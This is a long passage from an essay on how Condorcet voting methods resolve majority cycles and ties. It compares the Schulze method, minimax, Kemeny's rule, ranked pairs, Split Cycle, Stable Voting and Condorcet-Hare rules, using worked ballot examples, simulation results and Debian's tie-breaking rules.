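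| Independence of clones | Adding clones does not help or hurt their group. | One clone can replace another in any path to or from an outsider. |
| Prudence | The largest majority that the final order overrules is as small as possible. | Each overruled victory belongs to a loop of victories at least as large, and any order must overrule one of them. |

He also proves that ties become rare as the number of voters grows, and that one suitable extra ballot can make any tied candidate the sole winner.

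The basic method lacks composition consistency, but Schulze also defines a longer version that breaks ties. He states that this version ranks clones as it would if nobody else had stood. In Berker and colleagues' 15-voter example, it would therefore place P above Q, as most of the voters do, instead of leaving the two clones tied.

### What it does not guarantee

Schulze gives an example with six candidates in which two people make their favourite lose by voting. With 19 voters, P wins. If two more people vote, both ranking the candidates P, T, U, R, Q, S, the winner becomes S, their last choice.

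The middle rankings on the new voters' ballots cause the harm. Before they voted, P's strongest path to S ran through Q and R, and its weakest victories were 11–8. S's strongest path to P included a victory of only 10–9. The new voters prefer R to Q, which cuts Q's victory over R from 11–8 to 11–10. They also prefer T to U, which raises T's victory over U from 10–9 to 12–9. S now has a path to P through T and U in which every victory is at least 12–9, and P has no path to S stronger than 11–10.

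This does not contradict monotonicity, which concerns existing voters who move the winner up and leave the other candidates in the same order. It cannot happen under minimax, because two extra ballots with P first reduce the margin of each of P's defeats by two, and no rival's worst defeat can shrink by more than that. Schulze writes that his method keeps all the important properties of minimax, so he apparently does not count this guarantee as important. It might be important to an organisation that wants to assure members that voting for their favourite cannot hurt.

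The candidate in last place can also affect who wins. Arora and colleagues give an example with these margins: P over R by 6, Q over R by 5, P over S by 4, R over S by 3, S over Q by 2 and Q over P by 1. The Schulze order is P, Q, R, S. P ranks above Q only because of the path from P through S to Q, which has strength 2. If S withdraws, Q beats both remaining rivals and becomes the Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs elects Q whether or not S stands.

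The method may not rank all the losers. Arora and colleagues proved that when the margins all differ, one candidate ranks above all the others and one ranks below them all, but any number of those in between may have no order among themselves. Two of them can have equally strong paths to each other if the paths share their weakest link. This is another reason to prefer ranked pairs for filling vacancies from the original ballots.

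### Who uses it

Schulze proposed the method in 1997 to people interested in the mathematics of elections, and subscribers to a specialist mailing list discussed it over the next year. Two software projects later adopted it: Debian in June 2003, by a vote of its members of 144 to 16, and Gentoo in 2005. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it to elect board members in 2008, 2009 and 2011, and the Pirate Party of Sweden adopted it in 2009.

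Larger parties began using the method later. According to Schulze, Italy's Five Star Movement, with about 120,000 members, has used it since 2013, and Spain's Podemos, with about 520,000, since 2017. The Spanish city of Silla, which has about 20,000 inhabitants, adopted it for referendums in 2016.

In *A New Monotonic, Clone-Independent, Reversal Symmetric, and Condorcet-Consistent Single-Winner Election Method*, Schulze (2017) counted more than 60 organisations using his method, with over 700,000 members in total. In the October 2026 version of his main paper, he counts more than 200, with over four million members. He concludes that more people use his method than all other single-winner Condorcet methods combined.

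The growth is impressive, but the membership figure is a poor guide to how many people have voted with the method. Schulze's list includes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 486,000 members, which he says uses the method to manage conference reviews and elect conference chairs. Many of the largest Swedish organisations on the list use the method through one program, VoteIT, which they may have chosen for reasons other than the Schulze method.

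### Is it too hard to understand?

Critics often complain that ordinary voters cannot follow the method. Voters have to imagine all the paths between two candidates, find the weakest link in each, and compare the strongest path in each direction. A's supporters might reasonably wonder why opinions of B made their candidate lose to E.

Defenders reply that Debian's dropping procedure is easier to explain. In a cycle of three candidates, it ignores the narrowest defeat and elects the candidate who suffered it. Most voters can probably follow that, although ranked pairs and minimax give the same result in this case, so the same explanation works for them.

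The reply is less convincing for larger cycles. Each time a defeat is dropped, someone has to trace paths again to find the leading group. The order in which defeats are dropped can also look strange. On the 45 ballots, E's victory over A is dropped first, yet E wins.

It may be more useful to explain a particular result than the general rule. An official could announce that only C beat E, with 24 votes, and that E has a path to every other candidate in which each victory has at least 25 votes. This explanation is about as short as the one for ranked pairs, and anyone can check it against the published counts. It is this short because E has only one defeat. With a more complicated result, the official might have to publish a separate path and division into groups for each rival.

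Debian's experience does not help much in judging the complaint, because its members are mostly software developers, who may find paths through a network easier to picture than other people do. Members of the Swedish Kennel Club, also on Schulze's list, would be a better test, but a club can use the method without its members understanding the count. Many may be content to rank the candidates and leave the counting to software.

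## Deciding from the ballots cast: other rules, and how much the choice matters

Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, is simpler than the Schulze method. On the 45 ballots it also elects E:

| Candidate | Worst defeat | Margin | Extra ballots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 21–24 against C | 3 | 4 |
| A | 20–25 against B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 17–28 against D | 11 | 12 |
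| B | 16–29 against C | 13 | 14 |
| D | 12–33 against B | 21 | 22 |

The last column shows how many new voters, all ranking a candidate first, it would take to make that candidate a Condorcet winner. E would need four and A would need six. CIVS, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, offers five completion rules and uses a version of minimax by default. Its guide recommends minimax as the rule that finds the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner by this measure.

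Minimax can also elect the same candidate when every voter reverses their ballot, which means it treats that candidate as both the best and the worst. According to Schulze, the mathematician Donald Saari pointed out this fault. In the example with 27 voters and three clones, minimax elects the candidate who loses to everybody. With the ballots reversed, that candidate beats each clone by 3 and wins again.

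Richard Darlington, who designed the version that CIVS uses, thinks minimax is the best rule anyway. In *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), he simulated elections with a Condorcet winner, moved that winner from first place to last on one ballot, and kept the cases in which this created a cycle. A variant of minimax picked the original winner in 80,520 of 100,000 trials, and the Schulze method did so in 71,255. But the test favors minimax, because changing one ballot reduces each of the original winner's margins by only two. That candidate can therefore never lose by a margin of more than one, so plain minimax always puts them first or tied for first.

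*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) reports a later test. When a simulated election had no Condorcet winner, the program moved all 75 voters and counted again, up to five times, until a Condorcet winner appeared. When minimax disagreed with another rule, its choice was over 2.5 times as likely as the other rule's to be the eventual Condorcet winner. The Schulze method came second. This test also favours candidates with narrow defeats, but for a better reason, since small changes of opinion reverse narrow defeats first. If a completion rule is meant to predict what the voters would settle on later, this result supports minimax, at least for voters who change their minds as the simulated ones did.

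### Condorcet's own rule

Condorcet gave a rule for cycles in his *Essai* of 1785. His first example has 60 voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | X Y Z |
| 17 | Y Z X |
| 2 | Y X Z |
| 10 | Z X Y |
| 8 | Z Y X |

Y beats Z by 42 to 18, Z beats X by 35 to 25, and X beats Y by 33 to 27. Condorcet's rule sets aside the smallest majority, X over Y, and the other two give the order Y, Z, X. Y wins, although X has the most first choices.

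With more than three candidates, it is hard to know what Condorcet meant. Barnett translates two versions of his rule in *The French Connection*. In Condorcet's preface, the assembly takes the majorities from the largest down and decides as soon as they produce a result. In the main text, it starts with all the majorities and, if they contradict one another, deletes the smallest ones in turn.

Neither instruction settles the 45-ballot example. Deleting from the bottom removes six majorities before the last loop disappears. The four that remain are B over D, E over D, A over D and C over B, which don't rank A, C and E against one another. Working from the top, the fifth majority (D over C) contradicts two earlier ones. An assembly that skipped it and carried on would be using ranked pairs, but Condorcet didn't mention skipping or give a worked example. The nineteenth-century mathematician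 Isaac Todhunter complained that the "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works.

### Young's reading and Kemeny's rule

The economist H. P. Young proposed a solution in 1988. Young (1990) explains in *Condorcet's theory of voting* that Condorcet believed the candidates have a correct order, from best to worst, which voters sometimes misjudge. Each ballot is therefore fallible evidence about that order. A cycle means that at least one majority is mistaken, and the rule should choose the order most likely to be correct.

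The calculation is short. Suppose that a voter comparing two candidates gets the answer right with probability p, which is more than one half, and that errors are independent. The 45 voters make 450 comparisons between them. If some order is the correct one and a of the comparisons agree with it, the probability of getting exactly these ballots is proportional to

p^a × (1 − p)^(450 − a).

Each extra agreement multiplies this by p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1. The most likely order is therefore the one that agrees with the most comparisons. (Requiring each voter's answers to form a consistent ranking rescales the probability by the same factor for every order, so the conclusion stands.)

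Choosing that order is Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, who published it in 1959. In Condorcet's example, the order Y, Z, X agrees with 104 of the 180 comparisons, and the next best, X, Y, Z, agrees with 100. On the 45 ballots, the best order with each candidate at the top is:

| Order | Agreements |
|---|---|
| E B A D C | 260 |
| A C E B D | 259 |
| C E B A D | 258 |
| B E A D C | 251 |
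| D A C E B | 217 |

Kemeny's rule elects E, but E's best order has only one more agreement than A's. If p is 0.6, that makes E's best order 1.5 times as likely as A's. Even on Young's reading, E has only about a 50 per cent chance of being the best candidate, compared with 31 per cent for A, 18 per cent for C and 1 per cent for B. Each figure is the total probability of the 24 orders that put that candidate first, assuming every order was equally likely before the vote.

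The reading suits a committee choosing the site least likely to flood better than a club choosing where to go on holiday, which probably isn't looking for a correct answer. Independence is also a strong assumption, because members who have read the same misleading report will tend to make the same mistake. Young also showed that one can justify the rule without supposing that a correct answer exists, because it is the only ranking rule that meets a certain set of general conditions, including a version of the requirement that irrelevant candidates should not affect the result.

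Kemeny's rule is vulnerable to clones, however. Suppose 6 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, another 5 rank them Y, Z, X, and 4 rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by a margin of 5, Y beats Z by 7 and Z beats X by 3, so the rule overrules Z's victory and elects X. Now add a copy of Z, whom everyone ranks just below the original. Putting X first now means overruling two victories with a margin of 3 each, for a total of 6, while putting Y first means overruling only X's victory over Y, which has a margin of 5. The winner changes from X to Y, although no voter has changed how they rank X and Y relative to each other.

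### "Whenever we are forced to elect"

Supporters of completion rules often cite Condorcet as their founder. But in Barnett's translation, the rule in his preface applies "whenever we are forced to elect". Just before it, Condorcet writes that contradictory majorities cannot arise "without indicating uncertainty in [the] opinions" of the voters, which sounds much like the view that the voters have not yet decided.

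The condition was probably deliberate, because he made a similar distinction elsewhere in the preface. He thought an assembly could keep the ordinary system of one vote each only if it was "not required to elect on the spot" and could insist on a candidate with more than half the votes. He was evidently thinking of both bodies that must decide at once and bodies that can wait.

Still, these passages do not recommend a revote. They leave open what an assembly with a cycle should do if it has time. In an essay of 1793, Condorcet described rejecting the smallest majorities as the normal procedure, without the condition. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, reports the historian Keith Baker's view that cycles interested Condorcet only because they could prevent a correct choice. If so, the main question for him would have been whether waiting made a correct choice more likely. Condorcet's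 writings do not fully support either side, but the 1785 wording supports a revote more than is usually acknowledged.

### Split Cycle

Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed, identifies the smallest victory in every cycle, then discards all of those victories at once. Each remaining victory counts as a defeat for the loser, and the undefeated candidates win.

On the 45 ballots, the rule discards four victories:

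| Discarded victory | Margin | A cycle in which it is the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| E over A | 1 | E over A, A over C, C over E |
| C over E | 3 | C over E, E over D, D over C |
| B over A | 5 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| D over C | 11 | D over C, C over B, B over D |

The other six stand. A defeats C, both C and E defeat B, and A, B and E all defeat D. Nobody defeats A or E, so both win under Split Cycle. They are the two "immune" candidates, meaning that for each head-to-head loss they have a chain of majorities, all at least as large as that loss, leading back to the candidate who beat them.

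At least one candidate is always undefeated. If every candidate still had a defeat, those defeats would include a cycle, and the rule would already have discarded the smallest victory in it.

Holliday and Pacuit designed Split Cycle partly to deal with candidates who spoil an election for someone else without being clones. If P would win without Q in the race, and more voters prefer P to Q than Q to P, then P is still among the Split Cycle winners when Q joins. Like minimax, Split Cycle also guarantees that adding ballots that rank a winner first cannot make that winner lose.

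However, it sometimes leaves more than one candidate. Holliday and Pacuit suggest choosing at random if a decision is urgent, and otherwise holding a runoff in which additional voters could take part. A runoff between A and E would elect E by 23 to 22 if the same people voted and nobody changed their mind.

### Stable Voting

Stable Voting, also by Holliday and Pacuit, chooses among Split Cycle's winners using the same ballots. It elects a candidate who would win if one opponent dropped out, and who does as well as possible head to head against that opponent. The procedure lists every match from both candidates' sides, from the largest margin to the smallest, with losing margins counted as negative. The winner is the first-named candidate in the first match where that candidate is undefeated under Split Cycle and would win without the other. To determine who would win without the other, the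 rule is applied again to the smaller field.

The three largest margins on the 45 ballots are all victories over D, by B (21), E (17) and A (15). So the first step is to find who would win without D. The table below shows the matches among A, B, C and E. Its third column uses the fact that, with three candidates, the rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the smallest defeat.

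| Match | Margin | Winner without the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| C against B | 13 | A |
| E against B | 9 | A |
| A against C | 7 | E |
| B against A | 5 | C |
| C against E | 3 | A |
| E against A | 1 | C |
| A against E | −1 | A |

The last match is the only one whose first-named candidate would win if the second were removed, so A would win without D. B's and E's victories over D therefore don't count in the full election, but A's does, so A wins. E also beats A and would win without A, but E's margin is only 1, whereas A beats D by 15.

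The website stablevoting.org has used Stable Voting in hundreds of elections. The method is awkward to explain to voters because its definition refers to Split Cycle at every stage. Simple Stable Voting drops that reference. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that the two rules would choose the same winner when all the margins differ, because the simple rule would always choose one of Split Cycle's winners.

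Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* that the conjecture is true for up to six candidates and false for seven or more.

Their proof for up to five candidates starts from a supposed counterexample in which the simple rule elects P because P would win without Q, but Split Cycle counts P as defeated. Q must be the one who defeats P, since anyone else would still defeat P after Q left, and the smaller election would already be a counterexample. Now let R be the winner without P. P must beat R by more than Q beats P, because otherwise the rule would have reached the match of R against P first and elected R. For the same reason, R must beat S, the winner without R, by more than Q beats P. The chain continues until it returns to someone already in it. If it returns to Q, it forms a cycle in which Q's victory over P is the smallest, so Split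 Cycle would have discarded that victory. With at most five candidates, the other ways of returning also lead to contradictions.

This reasoning does not extend to elections with more candidates. For six and seven candidates, Holliday and colleagues translated the question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The solver proved that there is no counterexample with six candidates, but found one with seven. Earlier random searches had found no counterexamples, so such elections are probably very rare. A committee with six candidates or fewer can use the simple definition without changing any result, provided no two margins are equal. With seven or more, it should say which version it has adopted.

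### Condorcet-Hare hybrids

The remaining approach ignores the size of the majorities. A Condorcet-Hare rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, as instant-runoff voting does. *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* (Green-Armytage, 2023) refers to four such rules, which always elect the same candidate when only three are running. The version on CIVS checks for a Condorcet winner after each elimination. Another, Smith-Hare, first removes everyone outside the Smith set and then eliminates candidates until one is left.

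On the 45 ballots, D is eliminated first, with 7 first choices, and those ballots pass to C. B and E then tie for last place with 8 each. Whichever of them is eliminated, A is next, with 10. C wins either way, beating E by 24 to 21 if B was eliminated, or B by 29 to 16 if E was.

C is a surprising winner because C lost to D by 28 to 17 and to A by 26 to 19. Charles Dodgson objected to a rule of this kind in 1876, using examples in which it did not elect the candidate who needed the fewest vote changes to beat everyone. The 45 ballots are another example. If two voters switched C and E, E would be the Condorcet winner, while C would need at least ten changes, six against D and four against A.

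Moving the winner up on some ballots can also make the winner lose. Suppose 8 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, another 7 rank them Y, Z, X, and 6 rank them Z, X, Y. There is a cycle, so Z is eliminated for having the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 14 to 7. If two of the Y, Z, X voters move X from last place to first, Y has only 5 first choices and is eliminated instead. Z then beats X by 11 to 10. With the original ballots, X also still wins if all 21 voters reverse their rankings, which is the fault Saari found in minimax.

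Supporters accept these faults mainly because the hybrids resist burying, in which voters rank a strong rival lower than they really think.

### The winners and the properties compared

The same 45 ballots produce three different winners:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Minimax, Schulze, Kemeny | E |
| Ranked pairs, River, Stable Voting | A |
| Condorcet-Hare, Smith-Hare | C |
| Split Cycle | A and E |

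Some of these methods are unsuitable for some purposes because of their general properties. The table draws on Schulze's comparison of election methods and on Holliday and Pacuit's results for Split Cycle. Smith-Hare is independent of clones because instant-runoff voting is.

| Rule | Winner always in the Smith set | Independent of clones | Moving the winner up cannot hurt | Cannot elect the same sole winner from reversed ballots | Fast with many candidates |
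|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kemeny | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| River | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith-Hare | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

An organisation that worries about near-identical candidates has a reason to avoid minimax and Kemeny. Ranked pairs, River and the Schulze method can elect different people, but the table shows no difference between them.

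### How often the rules disagree

All these rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they can disagree only when there is none. Some of them disagree with each other only when the cycle is fairly complicated. If the Smith set has three members and no two margins are equal, ranked pairs, River, Schulze, Kemeny, Split Cycle and Stable Voting all elect the member with the narrowest defeat by another member. Minimax does the same unless it picks someone from outside the set. The Condorcet-Hare rules can elect a different member. In Condorcet's 60-voter example, they eliminate Z and elect X by 33 to 27, while the others elect Y.

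Schulze reports two sets of simulations. The first, which Wright published in 2009, produced the figure of almost 99 per cent for agreement between the Schulze method and minimax. Schulze's own simulations include only elections in which every candidate belongs to the Smith set. The table gives the percentage of elections in which the rules chose the same winner:

| Candidates | Schulze and minimax (Wright) | Schulze and ranked pairs (Wright) | Schulze and minimax (full Smith set) | Schulze and ranked pairs (full Smith set) | Minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs and River all agree (full Smith set) |
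|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| 6 | 99.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 65.2 |
| 7 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 70.5 | 58.8 |
| 10 | – | – | 92.3 | 58.2 | 45.0 |

Wright's figures are presumably higher because many of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, which guarantees that the rules agree. They are a reasonable guide to how often the choice of rule would matter over many random elections. Schulze's figures are more relevant to an organisation that already has a large cycle, and they show much more disagreement.

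Schulze's simulations, though, generate the results of contests directly instead of simulating voters. The program puts all the candidates in one loop, decides the other contests at random, and then puts the victories in a random order of size. It did this a million times for each number of candidates. Real voters' opinions have more structure than that, and a ten-candidate Smith set would be extraordinary in a real election, so the figures are weak evidence of how often disagreements happen in practice.

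Schulze counts the high rate of agreement with minimax in favour of the Schulze method, since he designed it partly to follow minimax wherever possible without sharing minimax's faults. That will persuade people who already think the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest should win, but supporters of ranked pairs have no particular reason to want agreement with minimax.

There is little evidence from real ballots about how often the rules disagree. CIVS lets anyone viewing a poll see who would have won under each of its five rules, and its guide says that they usually agree, especially about the first few places, but gives no count. Four rules can each elect a different candidate, as minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs and River do in an example of Schulze's with 97 voters and six candidates.

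### Does disagreement make the result arbitrary?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles and related theorems destroy the idea of a coherent "will of the people". The 45 ballots seem to support his argument. If reasonable rules can elect A, C or E from the same ballots, the outcome depends partly on who chose the rule.

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, reply that the ballots can still settle a good deal. They propose six conditions for saying that one candidate defeats another. The most distinctive weakens a requirement of the economist Kenneth Arrow that if every voter compares X and Y in the same way in two elections, and X defeats Y in the first, then X must defeat Y in the second. Holliday and Pacuit require this only if the second election has no new or stronger cycles involving X and Y. A cycle can then be a reason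 to withhold a judgment that would otherwise be sound. They prove that Split Cycle's definition of defeat settles the most contests of any that meets all six conditions.

On this account, the 45 ballots rule out B, C and D, leaving A and E, a much smaller range than we would expect from Riker's argument. But the conditions are open to dispute. Supporters of a Condorcet-Hare rule would still elect C, and supporters of Kemeny's rule would sometimes elect a candidate who is defeated under Split Cycle. In the example with a copied Z, Kemeny's rule elects Y even though X defeats Y.

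The rules disagree because they are designed for different aims, which people can discuss before a vote. Minimax elects the candidate who needs the fewest extra supporters, Kemeny's rule estimates a correct ranking, and ranked pairs gives priority to the largest majorities. An organisation that cares most about one of these aims has a good reason to choose the rule that serves it. If it chooses in advance, the result is not arbitrary in the way a chair's decision after the count would be.

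The choice between A and E is still partly a matter of convention, because each had some rival whom a majority preferred. A fair procedure may be justification enough for an organisation that needs a decision, but one that wants the result to express a settled preference has less reason to be satisfied with any of these rules.

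## When a completion rule ends in a tie

No two margins on the 45 ballots are the same, so ranked pairs, River and the Schulze method each produce a single winner. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) requires that a rule meant for large elections not produce a tie when all the margins differ. But when margins are equal, the three methods may leave more than one candidate, and equal margins are common in a small electorate.

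Charles Dodgson gave an example with 11 electors and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | X Y Z |
| 2 | X Z Y |
| 4 | Y Z X |
| 1 | Z Y X |
| 2 | Z X Y |

X beats Y by 6 to 5, Y beats Z by 6 to 5, and Z beats X by 7 to 4. Ranked pairs first accepts Z's victory over X, which is the largest, but the other two victories are the same size. If the method accepts X's victory over Y next, the order is Z, X, Y and Z wins. If it accepts Y's victory over Z next, the order is Y, Z, X and Y wins.

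Most of the other rules also end in a tie. Under minimax, Y and Z tie because each has a worst defeat of 5 to 6. Under the Schulze method, they tie because Y's victory over Z and Z's path to Y through X both have strength 6. Kemeny's rule gives two best orders, Z > X > Y and Y > Z > X, which each agree with 18 of the 33 comparisons. Only the Condorcet-Hare rules produce a single winner. They eliminate Z, who has the fewest first choices, and elect X, who has the heaviest defeat of the three.

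Y's supporters can argue that Y should win for having beaten Z. Z's supporters can reply that Z beat X by three votes while Y lost to X, and Dodgson thought Z had the strongest claim if the electors had to choose someone. Head-to-head results also can't break the tie when three tied candidates beat one another in a loop. Any extra test of this kind is a second completion rule, which the organisation would have to adopt before the vote, like the first.

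### Why small electorates tie so often

In a cycle of three, the rules based on margins tie whenever the two smallest majorities are equal. This always happens with five voters and complete rankings. Each majority needs at least three votes, for a total of at least nine. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three results, so the total cannot exceed ten. That leaves at most one extra vote, so at least two of the majorities must be 3 to 2. The same reasoning applies to three, six and eight voters. Seven is the smallest number of voters that can produce a cycle of three with a single smallest majority.

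Larger groups tie less often, but the decline is slow. If there are three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, about 82 per cent of cycles end in a tie with 11 voters, about 31 per cent with 101 and about 10 per cent with 1,001.

Real elections tie less often overall, mainly because most have a Condorcet winner. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) examined 307 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method each produced a tie in 6.8 per cent of them. In a different collection, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that ties were at least three times as frequent among elections without a Condorcet winner as among all elections. Both studies also count as ties elections in which two leading candidates drew with each other, so neither measures how often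 a cycle ends in a tie.

Theorists have often ignored ties because they are rare in large elections. In *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) object that an election with few voters can still be important. A board of seven choosing a chief executive is one example.

### Counting every possible winner

Tideman originally proposed trying every order of the equal victories and declaring a tie among all the candidates who win under at least one order. On the 11 ballots, Y and Z tie. Researchers call this "parallel universes" tie-breaking, although it identifies the tied candidates without choosing between them.

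Freeman and colleagues give a good reason for defining a tie in this way. A tiny change in the weight of each ballot can break the tie. Under rules such as ranked pairs, a candidate wins in some order if and only if some such change would make that candidate the sole winner. Other ways of handling equal numbers can elect someone whom no such change would elect.

On the 45 ballots, for example, B and E tie for elimination under the Condorcet-Hare rules once D is out, and C wins whichever of them is eliminated first. If the officials eliminated both at once, only A and C would remain, and A would win by 26 to 19. One extra vote for either B or E would break the tie, and C would win.

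Trying every order has two drawbacks. First, it breaks independence of clones, the property Tideman designed ranked pairs to satisfy. Zavist and Tideman found an example with nine voters and seven candidates, two of them clones. One of the other candidates wins under some order when both clones stand, but under no order if a particular clone withdraws.

The second drawback is the number of orders. In that nine-voter example, ten victories have a margin of 3 and eleven have a margin of 1, which allows about 145 trillion orders. In *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, Brill and Fischer (2012) proved that unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can quickly determine in every case whether a particular candidate wins in at least one order. This applies even to methods that don't check the orders one by one. Finding some winner is easy, because any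 order will do, and checking a proposed final ranking is easy too.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle gives a list of statements and a list of conditions, such as "the first statement is true or the third is false", and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. For each statement, the election includes a loop of four candidates with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Ranked pairs accepts the two larger victories and then whichever of the smaller ones comes first, so the order chosen for the smaller ones represents the statement being true or false. Another candidate loses to a different rival for each condition. That candidate can win only if chains of accepted victories lead from it to each of those rivals, and these chains all exist only if the choices satisfy every condition. A method that could always tell quickly whether this candidate can win could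 therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Brill and Fischer expected the problem to be manageable in practice, since few margins are equal when voters greatly outnumber candidates. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) developed search methods for finding all the tied winners. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* used search programs to analyse its 307 elections. Trying every order is much slower. When Döring and colleagues tested this on simulated elections without a Condorcet winner, it repeatedly exceeded their 30-minute limit with seven or more candidates.

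River avoids the difficulty because it accepts at most one defeat for each candidate, which lets a program follow all the orders together in a single pass. Döring and colleagues' program did this in less than a tenth of a second on the elections that the slower method could not handle.

### Putting equal victories in order

An organisation that wants one winner can instead fix a single order for the equal victories. The simplest way is to use a list of the candidates, perhaps alphabetical. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) describes a version that orders the pairs by the alphabetically later name in each, starting from the end of the alphabet. On the 11 ballots, it takes Y against Z before X against Y, so Y wins. If X and Z had swapped names, the same opinions would have elected the other tied candidate, which is hard to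 defend to the loser.

Zavist and Tideman use a voter's ranking instead, which an organisation can choose by drawing a ballot at random. Within each pair, the candidate the ballot ranks higher comes first. The pairs then follow the ballot's ranking of their first candidates or, if those are the same, of their second candidates. Suppose the officials draw X Z Y. The pair X and Y starts with X, and the pair Z and Y starts with Z. The ballot ranks X above Z, so X's victory over Y comes first and Z wins. Zavist and Tideman proved that this version of ranked pairs is always independent of clones.

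Schulze also uses randomly drawn ballots, but in a different way. He puts all the ballots in random order. If the first voter agrees with one of two equal victories and disagrees with the other, the one the voter agrees with counts as stronger. If the voter agrees with both or with neither, the next ballot decides. The two procedures give different results on Dodgson's ballots:

| First ballot drawn | Number of such ballots | Ranked pairs, with Zavist and Tideman's procedure | Schulze method, with Schulze's procedure |
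|---|---|---|---|
| X Y Z | 2 | Z | next ballot decides |
| X Z Y | 2 | Z | Z |
| Y Z X | 4 | Y | Y |
| Z Y X | 1 | Y | next ballot decides |
| Z X Y | 2 | Y | Z |

Under the first procedure, Y has a 7 in 11 chance. Under the second, Y and Z have equal chances, because four ballots favour each and the others leave the decision open.

The first procedure can also, oddly, elect the tied candidate that the deciding voter likes less, because the drawn ballot only settles which victory the rule considers first. If the officials draw X Y Z, the winner is Z, and if they draw Z X Y, the winner is Y, so the voter's last choice wins in both cases. On five of the 11 ballots, the deciding voter would have preferred the other tied candidate. With Schulze's procedure, the deciding voter in this example always gets the tied candidate they prefer.

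Schulze breaks some ties without a random draw. If one candidate beats two others by the same amount, he first applies the method to those two alone, then treats the victory over the lower-placed one as stronger. In Berker and colleagues' 15-voter example, S beats P and Q equally. Because P beats Q, S's victory over Q counts as stronger than S's victory over P. This makes P's path to Q stronger than Q's path to P, so P wins without a random draw.

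### What each solution gives up

Ranked pairs cannot have every desirable property at once when margins are equal. The table combines the findings of Zavist and Tideman, Brill and Fischer, and Berker and colleagues:

| Order of equal victories | Treats candidates alike | Treats voters alike | Independent of clones | Quick to compute | Always names one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible order | yes | yes | no | no | no |
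| Fixed list of candidates | no | yes | not always | yes | yes |
| One named voter's ranking | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Each voter's ranking in turn, counting all the winners | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking on a randomly drawn ballot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, by chance |

Breaking ties with a fixed list of candidates can let a clone change the winner. Suppose one voter ranks Q above R, the other ranks R above Q, and alphabetical order gives the election to Q. Now suppose P enters and both voters rank P just below R. R beats P 2–0, while Q ties with both. If alphabetical order also decides which tie is broken first, the rule places P above Q. The final order is R, P, Q, so adding P changes the winner from Q to R.

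Brill and Fischer's trade-off is between the first two rows. Tideman's original version treats candidates alike but is hard to compute, while a fixed list is easy to compute but favours some candidates over others. Using one named voter, such as the chair, avoids both problems but gives that person extra power. The calculation is easy if the chair's ranking orders the victories before the count, but not if the chair waits to pick from all the tied winners, because finding them all is the same hard problem as in Tideman's version.

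A random ballot meets the requirement in every column, as long as the organisation accepts chance. The symmetrical three-voter example showed that no rule can do this without chance.

A committee with three or four serious candidates can check the possible orders by hand, so the difficulty of computation hardly matters. It matters more whether members would rather trust a chair or a random draw to break the tie.

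### Debian's casting vote and random choice

Debian uses both. On the 11 ballots, its procedure would drop the two 6 to 5 defeats together, leaving only X's defeat by Z. Y and Z would then both be undefeated, and the constitution lets the person with the casting vote choose between them. When the developers vote, this is the Project Leader, who also has an ordinary vote. On the Technical Committee, which settles disputes about Debian's software, it is the Chair.

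A casting vote is quick, and it gives its holder less power than letting a chair choose among all the candidates in a cycle. But it brings back some of the discretion that a completion rule is supposed to remove. The Project Leader's casting vote also appears to cover the election of the next leader, in which the sitting leader may be a candidate.

The constitution rules out a casting vote in the election of the Technical Committee's Chair. If several candidates remain, the Project Secretary selects a method for choosing the winner at random. This is sensible because all the members are automatically candidates, so anyone with a casting vote could use it to win. The committee has at most eight members, and if all eight rank every candidate, a cycle among three leading candidates always ends in a tie.

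### A last resort is still necessary

As Debian's rules show, an organisation that adopts a completion rule must also say what happens if the rule ties, whether that is a casting vote, drawing lots or a revote. Supporters of revotes can fairly point out that their opponents need a last resort too. Their opponents can reply that a completion rule makes the last resort necessary less often, and much less often in a large electorate.

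The practical case for a completion rule is much stronger in a large organisation than in a small committee. In a committee of five or eight, a completion rule based on margins cannot resolve a cycle of three without a tie-break, and the members can probably discuss the matter again the same evening. With thousands of voters, equal margins are unusual and a second vote is expensive.

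## The case for more debate and a second vote

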